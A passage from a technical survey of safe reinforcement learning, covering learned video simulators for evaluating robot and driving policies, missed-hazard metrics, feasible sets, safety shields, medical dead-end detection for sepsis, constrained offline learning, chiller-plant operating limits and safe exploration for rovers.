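where ρ_θ(π) is the value of policy π under settings θ. Kadian and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues, who trained four-legged robots this way and found that the policies held up on real machines. The method assumes that reality resembles some version within the range. If engineers draw the grip limit from 5 to 9 m/s², a policy that brakes at 40 metres never crashes in training, but it does on the wet road.

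Widening the range to start at 4 m/s² includes the wet road, but the objective is still an average. If all values are equally likely, braking at 40 metres now fails in one draw out of five, and training may still produce a policy that does this if the penalty for a crash is too small. If the range also includes ice, at 1 m/s², a policy that can't tell which surface it is on would have to brake 200 metres ahead on every road.

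Engineers can also correct the simulator with real logs. They fit a second model g to the differences between the simulator's predictions and the recorded results, then use f(s,a) + g(s,a) as the new prediction. This assumes that errors at new actions resemble errors at recorded ones. In the braking log the differences are all close to zero, so the corrected simulator still predicts 9 m/s² for full braking. Chebotar and colleagues use such differences to adjust the randomised settings. No method can extract the grip limit from a log of gentle braking, but a few hard stops on an empty, wet test track would supply it.

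### Robot policies in generated video

Many newer simulators are learned models whose rollouts are videos, so engineers don't have to model every object by hand. The model takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that the policy sees next. A person or another AI program then judges whether the task succeeded.

Google DeepMind's robotics team adapted its video model Veo to simulate robot trials. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds. In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. The team then used an image editor to add new backgrounds, distracting toys or unfamiliar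 objects, and recreated the edited scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these kinds of change was 0.86. The videos also showed a reason for some failures, such as the robot reaching for a banana when asked to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush.

Several teams reported even closer agreement. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) generated 4,186 attempts from the opening images of real trials and compared the scores with a public leaderboard of real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *ProWorld* (2026) made similar comparisons.

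| Study | Policies | Real results used for comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | 8 | More than 1,600 trials | 0.86 across altered scenes, for one policy |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Public leaderboard | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 90 matched sessions per policy | 0.983 |
| *ProWorld* | 3 | Four local tasks | 0.95 |

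The tests differ in difficulty. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the simulator received each policy's sequence of movements in advance, so the policy never had to react to a faulty generated image. In the test by Jeon and colleagues, the policy had to react to such images, and errors could build up over 30 seconds.

Contact between objects is a common source of failure. In the Veo simulator, an object sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Jeon and colleagues saw objects disintegrate or change shape after contact, and their automatic judge sometimes reported success when the video showed otherwise. *PlayWorld* (2026) warns that small errors in contact can grow until the simulator ranks policies inconsistently, and recommends training on a wide variety of contact events.

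Many of these errors make policies look better than they are. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 324,000 generated video segments from a public competition and 2,989 paired trajectories from eight tasks. The competition models often overestimated success, and the team lists contact-dependent failures as a remaining weakness. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality, although that comparison had only five real attempts per task and policy. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the older simulators showed completed tasks after failed grasps, so a line fitted to their results assigns a success rate of nearly 9 per cent to a policy that always fails. That comparison was with a conventional simulator, not a real robot.

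One likely reason some simulators show false successes is that their training videos mostly show people or robots succeeding. *ProWorld* added failed attempts to its training data, and its simulator then produced fewer false successes. The Veo simulator underestimated success rates, so people can't correct every simulator by subtracting a standard amount from its success rate.

Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator for its driverless cars, the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera and lidar data for events that the cars may never have met, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. It can also replay a recorded drive with a different choice, to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The announcement doesn't compare the simulator with real trials, and such a comparison may be impossible for a tornado. Realistic images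 are weak evidence of accuracy, since Ma and colleagues found that short-term realism mattered less than whether the simulator consistently followed the robot's actions over long attempts.

### Ranking, success rate and missed hazards

People who use a simulator to choose between policies need it to rank them correctly. The Veo team measured this with the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, we find every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate. We then average these differences over all the policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0. If three policies really succeed 60, 55 and 30 per cent of the time and the simulator swaps the first two, the differences are 0.05, 0.05 and 0, and their average is 0.033.

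People deciding whether a policy is good enough to use also need an accurate success rate from the simulator. The correlation between simulated and real rates doesn't measure this accuracy, since a simulator that adds 20 points to every policy's rate can still have a correlation of 1. We can measure the average gap between the simulated and real rates instead.

Assessing safety requires the *missed-hazard rate*, the share of real harmful events for which the simulator shows a safe outcome when started from the same situation. In an invented example, engineers test three policies for a delivery robot in 1,000 situations each, both in reality and in a simulator.

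| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real collisions | Simulated collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 95% | 20 | 1 |
| Q | 80% | 88% | 5 | 1 |
| R | 70% | 80% | 2 | 0 |

The ranking is perfect and the correlation is 0.999. The simulated success rates are about 8 points too high on average, which may be tolerable. But the simulator produced only two collisions, compared with 27 real ones, so it missed at least 25 (93 per cent). A company that looked only at the ranking would choose P, which collides ten times as often as R. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends counting near misses separately from actual violations, with a declared margin such as a minimum distance.

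A few real trials can correct a simulated success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70 per cent of 10,000 simulated attempts. In 50 situations that engineers also test on the real robot, it succeeds 36 times in simulation and 30 times in reality. The simulated rate is 12 percentage points too high in these situations, so the corrected estimate is 58 per cent. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, which similarly combines simulated and paired real trials and adds confidence intervals.

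The gain in precision depends on the correlation r between the simulated and real results of individual attempts. With the best weighting and unlimited simulated attempts, n real trials give as much precision as n/(1 − r²) real trials would alone. Fifty trials are equivalent to about 263 if r is 0.9, but only 55 if r is 0.3. In SureSim's low-correlation test, the simulated attempts added no precision. The high correlations in the table of studies can't substitute for r because they compare averages for whole policies, and a simulator can get every average right while being wrong about which attempts fail.

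### Crashes that the training videos lack

Fifty paired trials without a collision can't correct a simulated collision rate, and staging collisions to get more data defeats the purpose of the simulator. The Veo team first used its simulator to search for hazards, generating scenes with a dangerous object or a person nearby and looking for unsafe behaviour. In simulation, when the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, its gripper touched a person's hand. When it was told to close a laptop, it closed the laptop on a pair of scissors. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

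These examples show that the simulator can find real hazards, but not how often it misses them. To estimate that rate, the team would also have to test many scenes in which the simulator showed safe behaviour. Even after 1,600 real trials without an injury, the injury rate could still be as high as one in 530, at 95 per cent confidence. *Towards Safe World Models* adds that such a result applies only to the tested system version, scenarios and conditions.

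Recordings of past accidents let researchers test whether simulators miss hazards, without causing new accidents. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two driving simulators, Vista and GEM, on dashcam videos of 100 real crashes. It started them at four moments between 2 seconds and half a second before each collision, and gave them the path of the car with the camera. The simulators often generated a future without a crash. Some of the real crashes may still have been avoidable two seconds ahead, so an occasional crash-free future from that point is not necessarily an error, but that explanation is much weaker at half a second.

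The team traces the problem to the training data. Crashes are rare, and the drivers who record the data usually resolve a conflict before it becomes a crash, so the dangerous moments in these logs almost always end safely. Collecting more ordinary driving adds more dangerous moments that ended well, and a high visit count for them would therefore be misleading.

To fix this, the team trained a new simulator on a roughly equal mix of routine driving and videos from an accident collection, including 6,194 clips of crashes. The team reports that this simulator predicts collisions more faithfully. Because crashes are far more common in this mix than on the road, the simulator could also learn to predict crashes that wouldn't happen. So the team tested it on 150 clips of safe driving, including 50 from the accident collection so that it couldn't pass just by recognising the look of accident footage.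 The team reports a relatively low rate of false collisions.

A hundred crash scenes are enough to estimate a missed-hazard rate only to within about 14 percentage points, as with the recovery rate of the 100 patients on dose B. The scenes also include only the kinds of crash that dashcams happened to record. To test on a real vehicle, the team moved a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a research van, which a safety operator drove at low speed.

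## Forbidden states and the actions that lead to them

Suppose engineers list contact with a wall as the only forbidden state for a car. A car one metre from the wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s is still in a permitted state, but even full braking at 9 m/s² would only slow it from 72 to 70 km/h before it hits. A program that only checks each state against the list would not detect a problem until the impact.

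To act in time, the program needs the *feasible set*, which contains the states from which some policy can avoid the forbidden states from then on. A method from control theory, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, defines this set through the worst future violation. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, start from a function h(s) that is above 0 in forbidden states and at most 0 in all others. They then define

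V_h(s) = min over policies of ( max over future times t of h(s_t) )

A state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. The formula takes the maximum over time because a single violation counts as failure, whereas in a sum many safe hours could offset a crash. It takes the minimum over policies because a state is feasible if at least one policy avoids every violation.

For the car, let h be its distance past the wall, as if it could drive through, so h is negative in front of the wall. The best policy is to brake fully. At speed v and deceleration b, the car stops after v²/(2b) metres, so V_h is v²/(2b) minus the distance to the wall.

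| Distance to the wall at 20 m/s | V_h on a dry road (b = 9) | V_h on a wet road (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | −38 | −10 |
| 30 m | −8 | 20 |
| 1 m | 21 | 49 |

The forbidden state is the same on both roads, but 30 metres is enough to stop only on the dry one. People can declare the forbidden states without knowing about tyres. The feasible set also depends on how the car responds, which engineers have to learn from a log or a simulator. The simulator that allowed braking at 9 m/s² on every surface would wrongly include 30 metres in the feasible set for a wet road.

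### An average that hides a disaster

A constrained Markov decision process limits the expected total cost instead of banning states. Suppose a robot's runs last 1,000 steps, each step of contact with a person has a cost of 1, and the limit is an average of 10 per run. The robot touches nobody in 99 runs out of 100, but in the other run it pins someone against a wall for 900 steps. The average cost is 9 per run, so the policy meets the limit.

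A test may also miss a rare disaster. Keswani and colleagues follow the usual protocol for a standard set of safety benchmarks and evaluate three trained policies on 20 runs each. If a disaster occurs in one run in a hundred, there is a 55 per cent chance that it occurs in none of those 60 runs.

Limiting the average harm works when harms add up, such as wear on a pump or the minutes an office is overheated. For a crash or a death, people want a ban. Because a strict ban may leave no action available, they may instead want a low limit on the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state.

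### A shield built from visit counts

A *shield* removes the actions whose risk is too high before the learner chooses among the rest. Most shields need a reliable model of the environment. Galesloot and colleagues build theirs in five steps from a log, a list of forbidden states, a list of target states and a map of which transitions are possible.

1. Estimate the probability of each possible transition and put an interval around it with half-width √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N(s,a)) ). Here δ_T is the total error probability divided by the number of possible transitions.
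2. Give every target state a value of 1 and every forbidden state a value of 0. For all other states, compute the lowest probability of reaching a target before a forbidden state that the intervals allow:

   Q(s,a) = min over P in the intervals of Σ_s′ P(s′)·V(s′), with V(s) = max_a Q(s,a)

The method repeats this step until the values settle. It then keeps an action only if Q(s,a) > 1 − θ, where θ is the risk that people will tolerate. It sets the baseline's probability for every removed action to zero and divides the removed probability equally among the remaining actions. Finally, it runs SPIBB on the remaining actions, which changes the baseline only where records are plentiful.

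In an invented example, a robot on a landing has to reach its charger without falling down the stairs. It can take a direct path along the edge or a detour. The log records 8 falls in 400 trips on the direct path and no falls in 60 trips on the detour. With δ_T = 0.001, the half-widths are 0.10 for the direct path and 0.25 for the detour, so the worst-case risks are 12 per cent and 25 per cent. At θ = 0.2, the shield therefore keeps the direct path and removes the detour, even though all the recorded falls were on the direct path.

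Now suppose that one step earlier, half of 200 recorded trips led to the landing and half led straight to the charger. The interval allows up to 64 per cent to reach the landing, where the best remaining action has a worst-case risk of 12 per cent. The worst-case risk from the earlier state is therefore 0.64 × 0.12, or about 7.7 per cent.

The fourth step can even raise the true risk. If the baseline took the direct path 40 per cent of the time, and the detour is in fact harmless, the robot fell on about 0.8 per cent of trips under the baseline. With the detour removed, it falls on 2 per cent. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which only concerns the threshold of 20 per cent.

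The guarantee is also narrower than a limit on total risk. With high probability, each permitted action has at least one continuation that keeps the total risk from that action onward at or below θ. The shield does not count risks already taken, which Galesloot and colleagues accept to keep the computation manageable. Suppose that at every step an action has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, and the safest continuation after it has a 5 per cent chance. The action's risk is then 14.5 per cent, so the shield permits it at θ = 0.2. A policy that takes it ten times in a row has a 65 per cent chance of an accident.

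People must supply two inputs, including the map of possible transitions. If the map omits a transition from dose D to a fatal reaction, the shield assigns that reaction a probability of zero, even though nobody has ever received the dose. If the map includes the transition, the worst-case risk is 100 per cent, because there are no records of dose D. The proof also assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. Where none does, the program keeps the action that comes closest to the threshold and any others within a small margin of it, but the proof's guarantee no longer applies.

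### Four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on SPIBB and on DUIPI, a method that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each action's value. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average score over all runs and over the worst ten.

| Benchmark | States | Forbidden | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random decision problems | 50 | Five traps | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken, a boat above a waterfall | 26 | Going over the edge | 0.2 |
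| Frozen Lake, a slippery 8 × 8 grid | 64 | Holes in the ice | 0.2 |
| A small Pacman maze | About 118,000 | Meeting one of two ghosts | 0.01 |

The shielded methods generally had better averages and better worst runs than the unshielded ones when logs were small, but the two scored about the same when logs were large. The difference was greatest in the maze, where the ten worst shielded runs scored better than the average unshielded run at every log size. On the frozen lake, neither kind of policy reached the goal when learned from small logs, but the shielded policies avoided the holes, while the unshielded ones sometimes fell in.

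These scores don't directly measure the number of accidents. Only forbidden states have negative rewards, so a negative average proves that a policy sometimes enters one, but a positive average doesn't rule it out. If the goal scored 1 and a hole −1, a policy that fell into a hole on one attempt in ten and otherwise reached the goal would average 0.8.

The shield's proof probably explains little of the improvement with small logs. The random problems have 800 possible transitions and a total error probability of 0.1, so an action that can lead to a trap needs about 121 harmless records to pass. With three records, SPIBB's threshold in that test, the interval's half-width is 1.27, so it covers every possible probability. In the maze, such an action would need at least 80,000 records. The program must therefore have relied heavily on its rule for states where no action passes. That rule may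 work well in practice, but only these experiments support it.

A fixed θ also lets more actions pass as the log grows, because the intervals shrink. Some of these actions are mildly risky, so in some benchmarks the shielded baseline scored worse with more data.

### What a proof of safety costs

Suppose an action has N records, none of which led to harm. Hoeffding's inequality puts the risk below √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ). An exact calculation does much better here. If the true risk were p, the chance of N harmless results in a row would be (1 − p)^N, so we can rule out any p for which this is below δ. With δ = 0.001, the two methods require these numbers of records:

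| Risk to rule out | Hoeffding | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 95 | 31 |
| 1% | About 38,000 | About 687 |
| 0.01% | About 380 million | About 69,000 |

The Hoeffding count grows with the square of 1/p because the inequality has to cover results of any kind, including those that vary a great deal. The exact count grows only with 1/p. If none of the ward's 900 patients on dose A had a severe reaction, the exact bound would put the risk below 1 per cent, but Hoeffding's would only put it below 6.5 per cent. The 100 patients on dose B would be enough to put the risk below 20 per cent by either method, but the four on dose C would be too few by both.

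The last row matters for treatments with many steps. To keep the total risk of 100 decisions below 1 per cent, each decision can add only about 0.01 per cent, and the ward would need some 69,000 harmless records of each decision. A single harmful record raises all these counts.

Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and mention that tighter intervals may be possible. Their estimates also start with imaginary records of every possible outcome. With four imaginary records per outcome, an action with two possible outcomes needs about 130 harmless records instead of 95 to pass a threshold of 20 per cent. Strictly, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the recorded frequencies, not to estimates adjusted in this way.

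### Medical dead-ends

Proofs of this kind are not possible in intensive care, where the states are continuous and each patient's record is different. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) has the more modest goal of identifying treatments to avoid, rather than the best treatment. A *dead-end* is a state from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. This is worse than being outside the feasible set, where no treatment is certain to save the patient but the chance of survival may still be good.

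The method learns two value functions without discounting. For the function Q_D, a death scores −1 and everything else 0. For Q_R, a recovery scores 1 and everything else 0. Both assume the best possible treatment afterwards, so −Q_D(s,a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a, and Q_R(s,a) is the highest achievable probability of recovery. In a dead-end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment. To avoid dangerous treatments, a policy has to satisfy

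π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a)

A treatment that leads to death at least 80 per cent of the time can thus be chosen up to 20 per cent of the time. This restriction is weak when a much safer treatment is available, and a shield would remove the dangerous one.

If every stay ends in death or recovery, exact values would satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D, and one function would be enough. In practice, each comes from a separate neural network, and the second is a check on the first. The program raises a red flag for a treatment when Q_D falls below −0.25 and Q_R below 0.75. To flag a patient's state, it applies the same limits to the median values over all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The limits for a yellow flag are −0.15 and 0.85. The Q_D limits are far from the −1 that defines a dead-end, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading even a red flag as proof of one.

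They trained the networks on the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died, holding back a fifth of the patients for testing. Among those who died, the program flagged more than 12 per cent of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. It classified 2.7 per cent of these patients as being in a dead end 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent.

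Because most patients survive, even such a low rate matters. If the 48-hour figures apply to all 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors in the test group, the program flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived. Persistent flags were more informative. About a third of the patients who died (roughly 92) had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 per cent of the survivors (roughly 13).

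Fatemi and colleagues also compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, all flagged at some point. The two groups looked alike until shortly before the first flag, and the networks rated several other treatments as safer than the ones given. This could mean some deaths were preventable, but the ratings of those other treatments come from the same kind of extrapolation that made fitted Q-iteration fail. The researchers say this extrapolation is likely still occurring. Taking the median over treatments limits its effect on the flags but doesn't remove it from training. Overestimated values push Q_D towards 0, so the method is more likely to miss dangers than to raise false alarms. The team had not tested the method on another hospital's records or asked clinicians to judge its warnings.

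Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much the extrapolation mattered. They added the penalty from conservative Q-learning and replaced each average over all outcomes with an average over only the worst share of them. They measured the AUC on the records of 6,188 patients. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor.

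| | Average outcome | Worst share of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| With the penalty | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The penalty alone gives about four fifths of the total improvement. The effect of the worst-case average is harder to explain. Each stay ends in either −1 or 0, so averaging over the worst tenth of outcomes multiplies a small risk by ten, turning 4 per cent into 40, and doesn't change the order of treatments with small risks. The better AUC therefore probably comes from networks learning more accurately when they predict a whole distribution. Warnings came about ten hours earlier on average, but they also came earlier for patients who survived, so some of that time comes from raising alarms more readily for all patients.

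### Learning the feasible set from a log

Dead-end discovery only issues warnings. Other methods use a learned estimate of danger to train a policy. Keswani and colleagues set h to −1 for a state without a safety cost and to 25 for a state with one, then fit a hazard estimate Q_h to the log with the target

(1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max( h(s), V_h(s′) )

Training V_h reverses the uneven weights of implicit Q-learning, so that V_h approaches the lowest hazard among the recorded actions. Policy training then raises estimated reward in states where V_h is at most 0 and lowers the hazard in states where it is above 0, with a penalty throughout that keeps the policy near the recorded actions. In use, the policy generates several actions, discards those with Q_h above 0 and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the generated action with the lowest hazard.

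With the choice of −1 and 25, the ban allows some violations. If a violation is unavoidable n steps ahead, the state has the value −1 + 26·γⁿ. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is negative once n exceeds 324, so the state counts as feasible. The fit also averages over outcomes, so an action with a 3 per cent risk of immediate violation and no danger afterwards has a value of about −0.23 and counts as feasible too.

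The team tested the method, called FOCAL, on 26 simulated tasks with robots and cars. The table shows the average safety cost per run, converted from the published scores. FISOR is an earlier method by Zheng and colleagues that also learns a feasible set from a log.

| Group of tasks | Limit | Imitation | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9) | 10 | 77 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 5 | 53 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
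| MetaDrive (9) | 5 | 16 | 1.3 | 3.5 |

Both methods meet the limit in every task, and FOCAL earns more reward than FISOR in the first two groups. But a policy with an average cost of 3.9 can still enter forbidden states. Keswani and colleagues point out that the benchmark measures average cost, not whether a policy is safe in every state, and that filtering the proposals reduces violations without eliminating them.

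Averaging over trained policies also hides failures. In one task, where a car has to reach a goal among obstacles, FOCAL's average cost across three training runs was 0.65 times the limit, so the task counts as safe. But the standard deviation was 1.10, and since costs can't be negative, one of the three policies must have had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit.

Some recent methods keep the limit on expected cost and change how the program learns from the log. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to imitate recorded runs, given how much more cost the policy may incur. Few recorded runs have a cost close to the limit, so a model given the full limit as its allowance has few examples to imitate. The method therefore deletes every run that exceeded the limit, then relabels the others as if each had started with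 the full allowance. With a limit of 10, a run that cost 3 has 7 added to its remaining cost at every step. The resulting policies met their limits in 35 of 38 tasks.

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan et al., 2025) combines two constraints on sepsis treatment. One keeps the whole course of treatment, including the states it leads to, within the region that clinical records cover. The other is a safety cost based on medical knowledge, which can rule out a treatment even if clinicians often used it. The paper compares how often patients fall below set levels of blood oxygen and urine output under the learned policy and under standard care. A policy can do well in this comparison and still leave many patients below those levels.

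Yan and colleagues report a 78 per cent reduction in estimated mortality compared with clinicians. Nobody gave these treatments to patients, and the figure is as hard to believe as the one for the language model's sepsis policy. Keeping a policy within the recorded region makes such estimates rely less on extrapolation, but it doesn't correct for anything clinicians saw that is missing from the records.

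### Operating limits in two chiller plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, describes a trial in which people declared the limits for real machines. The trial took place at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the program chose 12 settings for the plant that chills water for the air conditioning.

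The engineers wrote two kinds of limit into a configuration file for each site. Limits on the settings themselves are easy to enforce, because the program never considers a setting outside its range. Another 24 limits applied to measurements that the program could influence but not set. For these, an ensemble of networks predicted the highest or lowest value that each measurement would reach within a fixed period. The program sampled 100,000 combinations of settings and kept those for which

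μ + α·σ ≤ u

where μ is the ensemble's average prediction, σ its standard deviation and u the limit. Suppose the water must stay below 8 degrees, and the networks predict a peak of 7.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The settings pass if α is 1 and fail if it is 2. Uncertainty about a limit always counts against a combination of settings. Uncertainty about energy use, on the other hand, could count in its favour when the program was exploring.

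The networks learned from what happened after each action while the plant's controllers ran as usual. The filter therefore checks whether past control kept the plant within its limits after similar actions. This test is stricter than membership of the feasible set, which requires only that some ideal policy could do so, and it can be done with logged data. The filter can still miss a violation that occurs after the prediction period ends.

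The team had considered penalizing violations, but found it very hard to get building operators to specify the penalties. It also concluded that nobody could guarantee limits on future measurements, because the program met them only as far as its predictions were correct. The engineers made manual adjustments where necessary. The building's own control system also checked every action and could change it before it reached the equipment. If no action passed the filter, Rawat explains, control returned to the plant's existing rules.

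The program used about 9 per cent less energy than those rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. In his 2026 survey, Rawat still cites this trial as the case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling. He describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

### How the protection fails

All these methods except dead-end discovery need someone to name the hazards. Killian and colleagues argue that this is often impossible, because nobody knows in advance how treatments and conditions will interact. If the ward's list includes low blood pressure but not kidney failure, a shield can allow a dose that destroys the kidneys, and a larger log only increases its confidence in that decision. Dead-end discovery learns from deaths instead of a list, but it finds only the hazards that kill patients before the record ends.

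An accurate list doesn't help if the program is wrong about the present state. A car 25 metres from the wall that measures its speed as 20 m/s seems to have almost 3 metres to spare on a dry road. If its true speed is 22 m/s, it needs 27 metres to stop. Medical records can also make a dangerous state look safe. Fatemi and colleagues averaged each measurement over four hours, so a blood pressure that falls from 65 to 40 for ten minutes lowers the average by only one point.

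When no permitted action is left, the program still has to do something. A car that can't avoid a wall 10 metres away should brake anyway, since this lowers the speed of impact from 72 to 53 km/h. The graded h in the car example could be extended to reward a slower impact, but a fixed score of 25 for any violation makes a gentle collision as bad as a violent one. The rule for medical dead-ends can't select any treatment in such a state, because it limits every treatment's probability to zero. Returning control to old rules, as the cooling plants did, works only if those rules can still handle the state the program has created.

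A log with no violations doesn't show where danger begins. If a hospital or plant has never had an accident, h is −1 in every record, and the hazard network learns to predict that everything is safe, possibly including actions that nobody has tried. A shield based on counts has the opposite problem because it rejects every rarely tried action that could lead to harm, including those that are actually harmless.

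Benchmarks largely avoid this problem because their logs contain many failures, but few hospitals or plants have such logs. Galesloot and colleagues, for example, recorded their logs with baseline policies that chose actions at random half of the time, and 95 per cent of the time above the waterfall.

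## Collecting new data under a limit on harm

New records would show where danger begins and which rarely tried actions are harmless, but collecting them requires trying those actions. People can limit the harm by banning every step that might enter a forbidden state. They can also limit the average loss, so that some trials may go badly as long as overall results stay close to the baseline's.

### Growing outward from a known safe region

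Under a ban, the program starts in a region that people already know to be safe and adds nearby states to it. Let g(s) be a measure of the safety of state s, and h the threshold below which a state is forbidden. Assume that g changes by at most L per unit of distance, as Khan and colleagues assumed for people's responses to an action. If l(s) is the lower confidence bound on the safety of a visited state s, the program admits a new state s′ when

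l(s) − L · d(s,s′) ≥ h

With a lower bound of 0.5, a threshold of 0 and L = 2, the program admits every state within 0.25 of the measured one. It can then go to the edge of the enlarged region, measure the safety there and apply the rule again. If the lower bound at the edge is 0.3, the region grows by another 0.15 in that direction, and if it is 0, the region stops growing there.

If the true L is 4, safety at that first edge can be as low as 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, so the program may enter a forbidden state even though it follows the rule correctly. Setting L too high is safe but can prevent any learning. If neighbouring states are 0.2 apart and the bound is 0.5, the program can move to them only when L is at most 2.5. With L = 3, it never leaves its starting region.

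Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, trace this approach to SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015. SafeOpt gets its confidence bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested point a predicted value and a standard deviation. The standard deviation usually grows with distance from measured points.

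SafeOpt can test any point it has certified as safe, regardless of what it tested before. This would suit a ward choosing a dose for each new patient, but a planetary rover has to drive from one place to the next. In 2016, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause extended the method to Markov decision processes by also requiring a safe path to each new state and a safe path back. Without the requirement for a safe path back, a rover could drive into a crater with a level floor and walls too steep to climb.

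### Why growth needs an assumption, and where it stops

Yang and colleagues proved that a safe region can't grow without some assumption of continuity. Their method, *safe equilibrium exploration*, keeps a list for each state and action of the next states that are still possible. The program may take an action only if every state on that action's list is permitted and offers another action that meets the same condition. The state-action pairs that meet this condition form a feasible set for the uncertain model.

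Suppose this set is already as large as the lists allow. To enlarge it, the program must remove a possible result from the list for some action outside the set, but it can collect records only inside the set. If the environment could behave in any way at all outside the set, those records could not rule out any result there.

The continuity assumption connects the two. If an action takes a robot to position 5 and L is 2, a state-action pair at a distance of 0.1 must lead to a position between 4.8 and 5.2. The program can therefore remove every other position from that pair's list. The method repeats two steps:

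1. Find the largest set of state-action pairs that is safe under the current lists.
2. Record the true result of every action in this set, then remove every result elsewhere that would require a change steeper than L.

The set never shrinks, and it stops growing when neither step changes anything, a point Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium. Some safe actions may remain outside the set because their lists still contain a dangerous result that no safe record can rule out. The program may also fail to reach a separate safe region. For example, a rover can't explore level ground on the far side of a ravine, even if that ground is safe.

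The team tested the method on three simulated control problems and reported no violations. The first was a double integrator, in which the program controls a moving point by changing its speed. The true L for this problem is 1.73, and the team tried several values at or above it.

| L given to the program | Rounds until growth stopped | Share of the truly feasible pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
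| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 16 per cent stopped nearly all exploration. The sharp drop between an L of 1.90 and an L of 2.00 probably comes from the grid. When two state-action pairs are one unit apart, an L of 1.90 rules out results two units apart, but an L of 2.00 allows them.

The size of the starting region mattered just as much. At the start, the program was given exact information about the states within two units of the centre. When the team reduced this radius to one unit, using L = 1.73, the program found only 0.44 per cent of the feasible pairs.

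The program found 52 per cent of the feasible pairs in the second problem, a pendulum, and 96 per cent in the third, a unicycle avoiding an obstacle. The team suggests that the remaining pendulum pairs may be impossible to certify safely, or that the algorithm may have left results on the lists that it could have removed. Finding every removable result is as hard as a well-known problem that nobody can solve efficiently, so the team used a quicker test that misses some.

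Even this quicker version needs a lot of computation. In the worst case, its running time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so doubling the pairs can make it take eight times as long. The double integrator has only 6,355 pairs. The absence of violations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the team built the starting lists around the true results. Engineers working on real equipment would need starting lists that include the true results too.

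### A faster method for a rover

Murali and colleagues designed CoLSafe-MDP to run on a rover's small computer. Updating a Gaussian process takes time that grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so the algorithm instead estimates the safety of each state by a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ. With a fixed grid of states, it only needs to keep running totals for each state, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

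The half-width of its confidence interval is

L·λ + a noise term that shrinks as nearby measurements accumulate

The first part allows for the difference between a state and its neighbours, and more measurements don't reduce it. The program certifies a state only if it passes the distance rule and the program can safely reach it and return. It also keeps an optimistic set of states that might still prove safe. To learn efficiently, it considers the certified states next to an uncertified state in the optimistic set and goes to the one with the widest interval.

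The team tested the algorithm on a map of Martian terrain with 40 × 40 cells, where slopes above 29 degrees were forbidden. Safety was minus the tangent of the slope, λ was 1 and L was 0.08. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, ten nearby measurements give a half-width of about 0.15. The rover can then admit the next cell only if the estimated slope in the cell it has measured is at most about 18 degrees. Even with unlimited measurements, the estimate must be below about 21.5 degrees. The rover therefore stops well short of the 29-degree limit and may leave safe ground unexplored.

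| | CoLSafe-MDP | Gaussian-process method |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0 | 1 |
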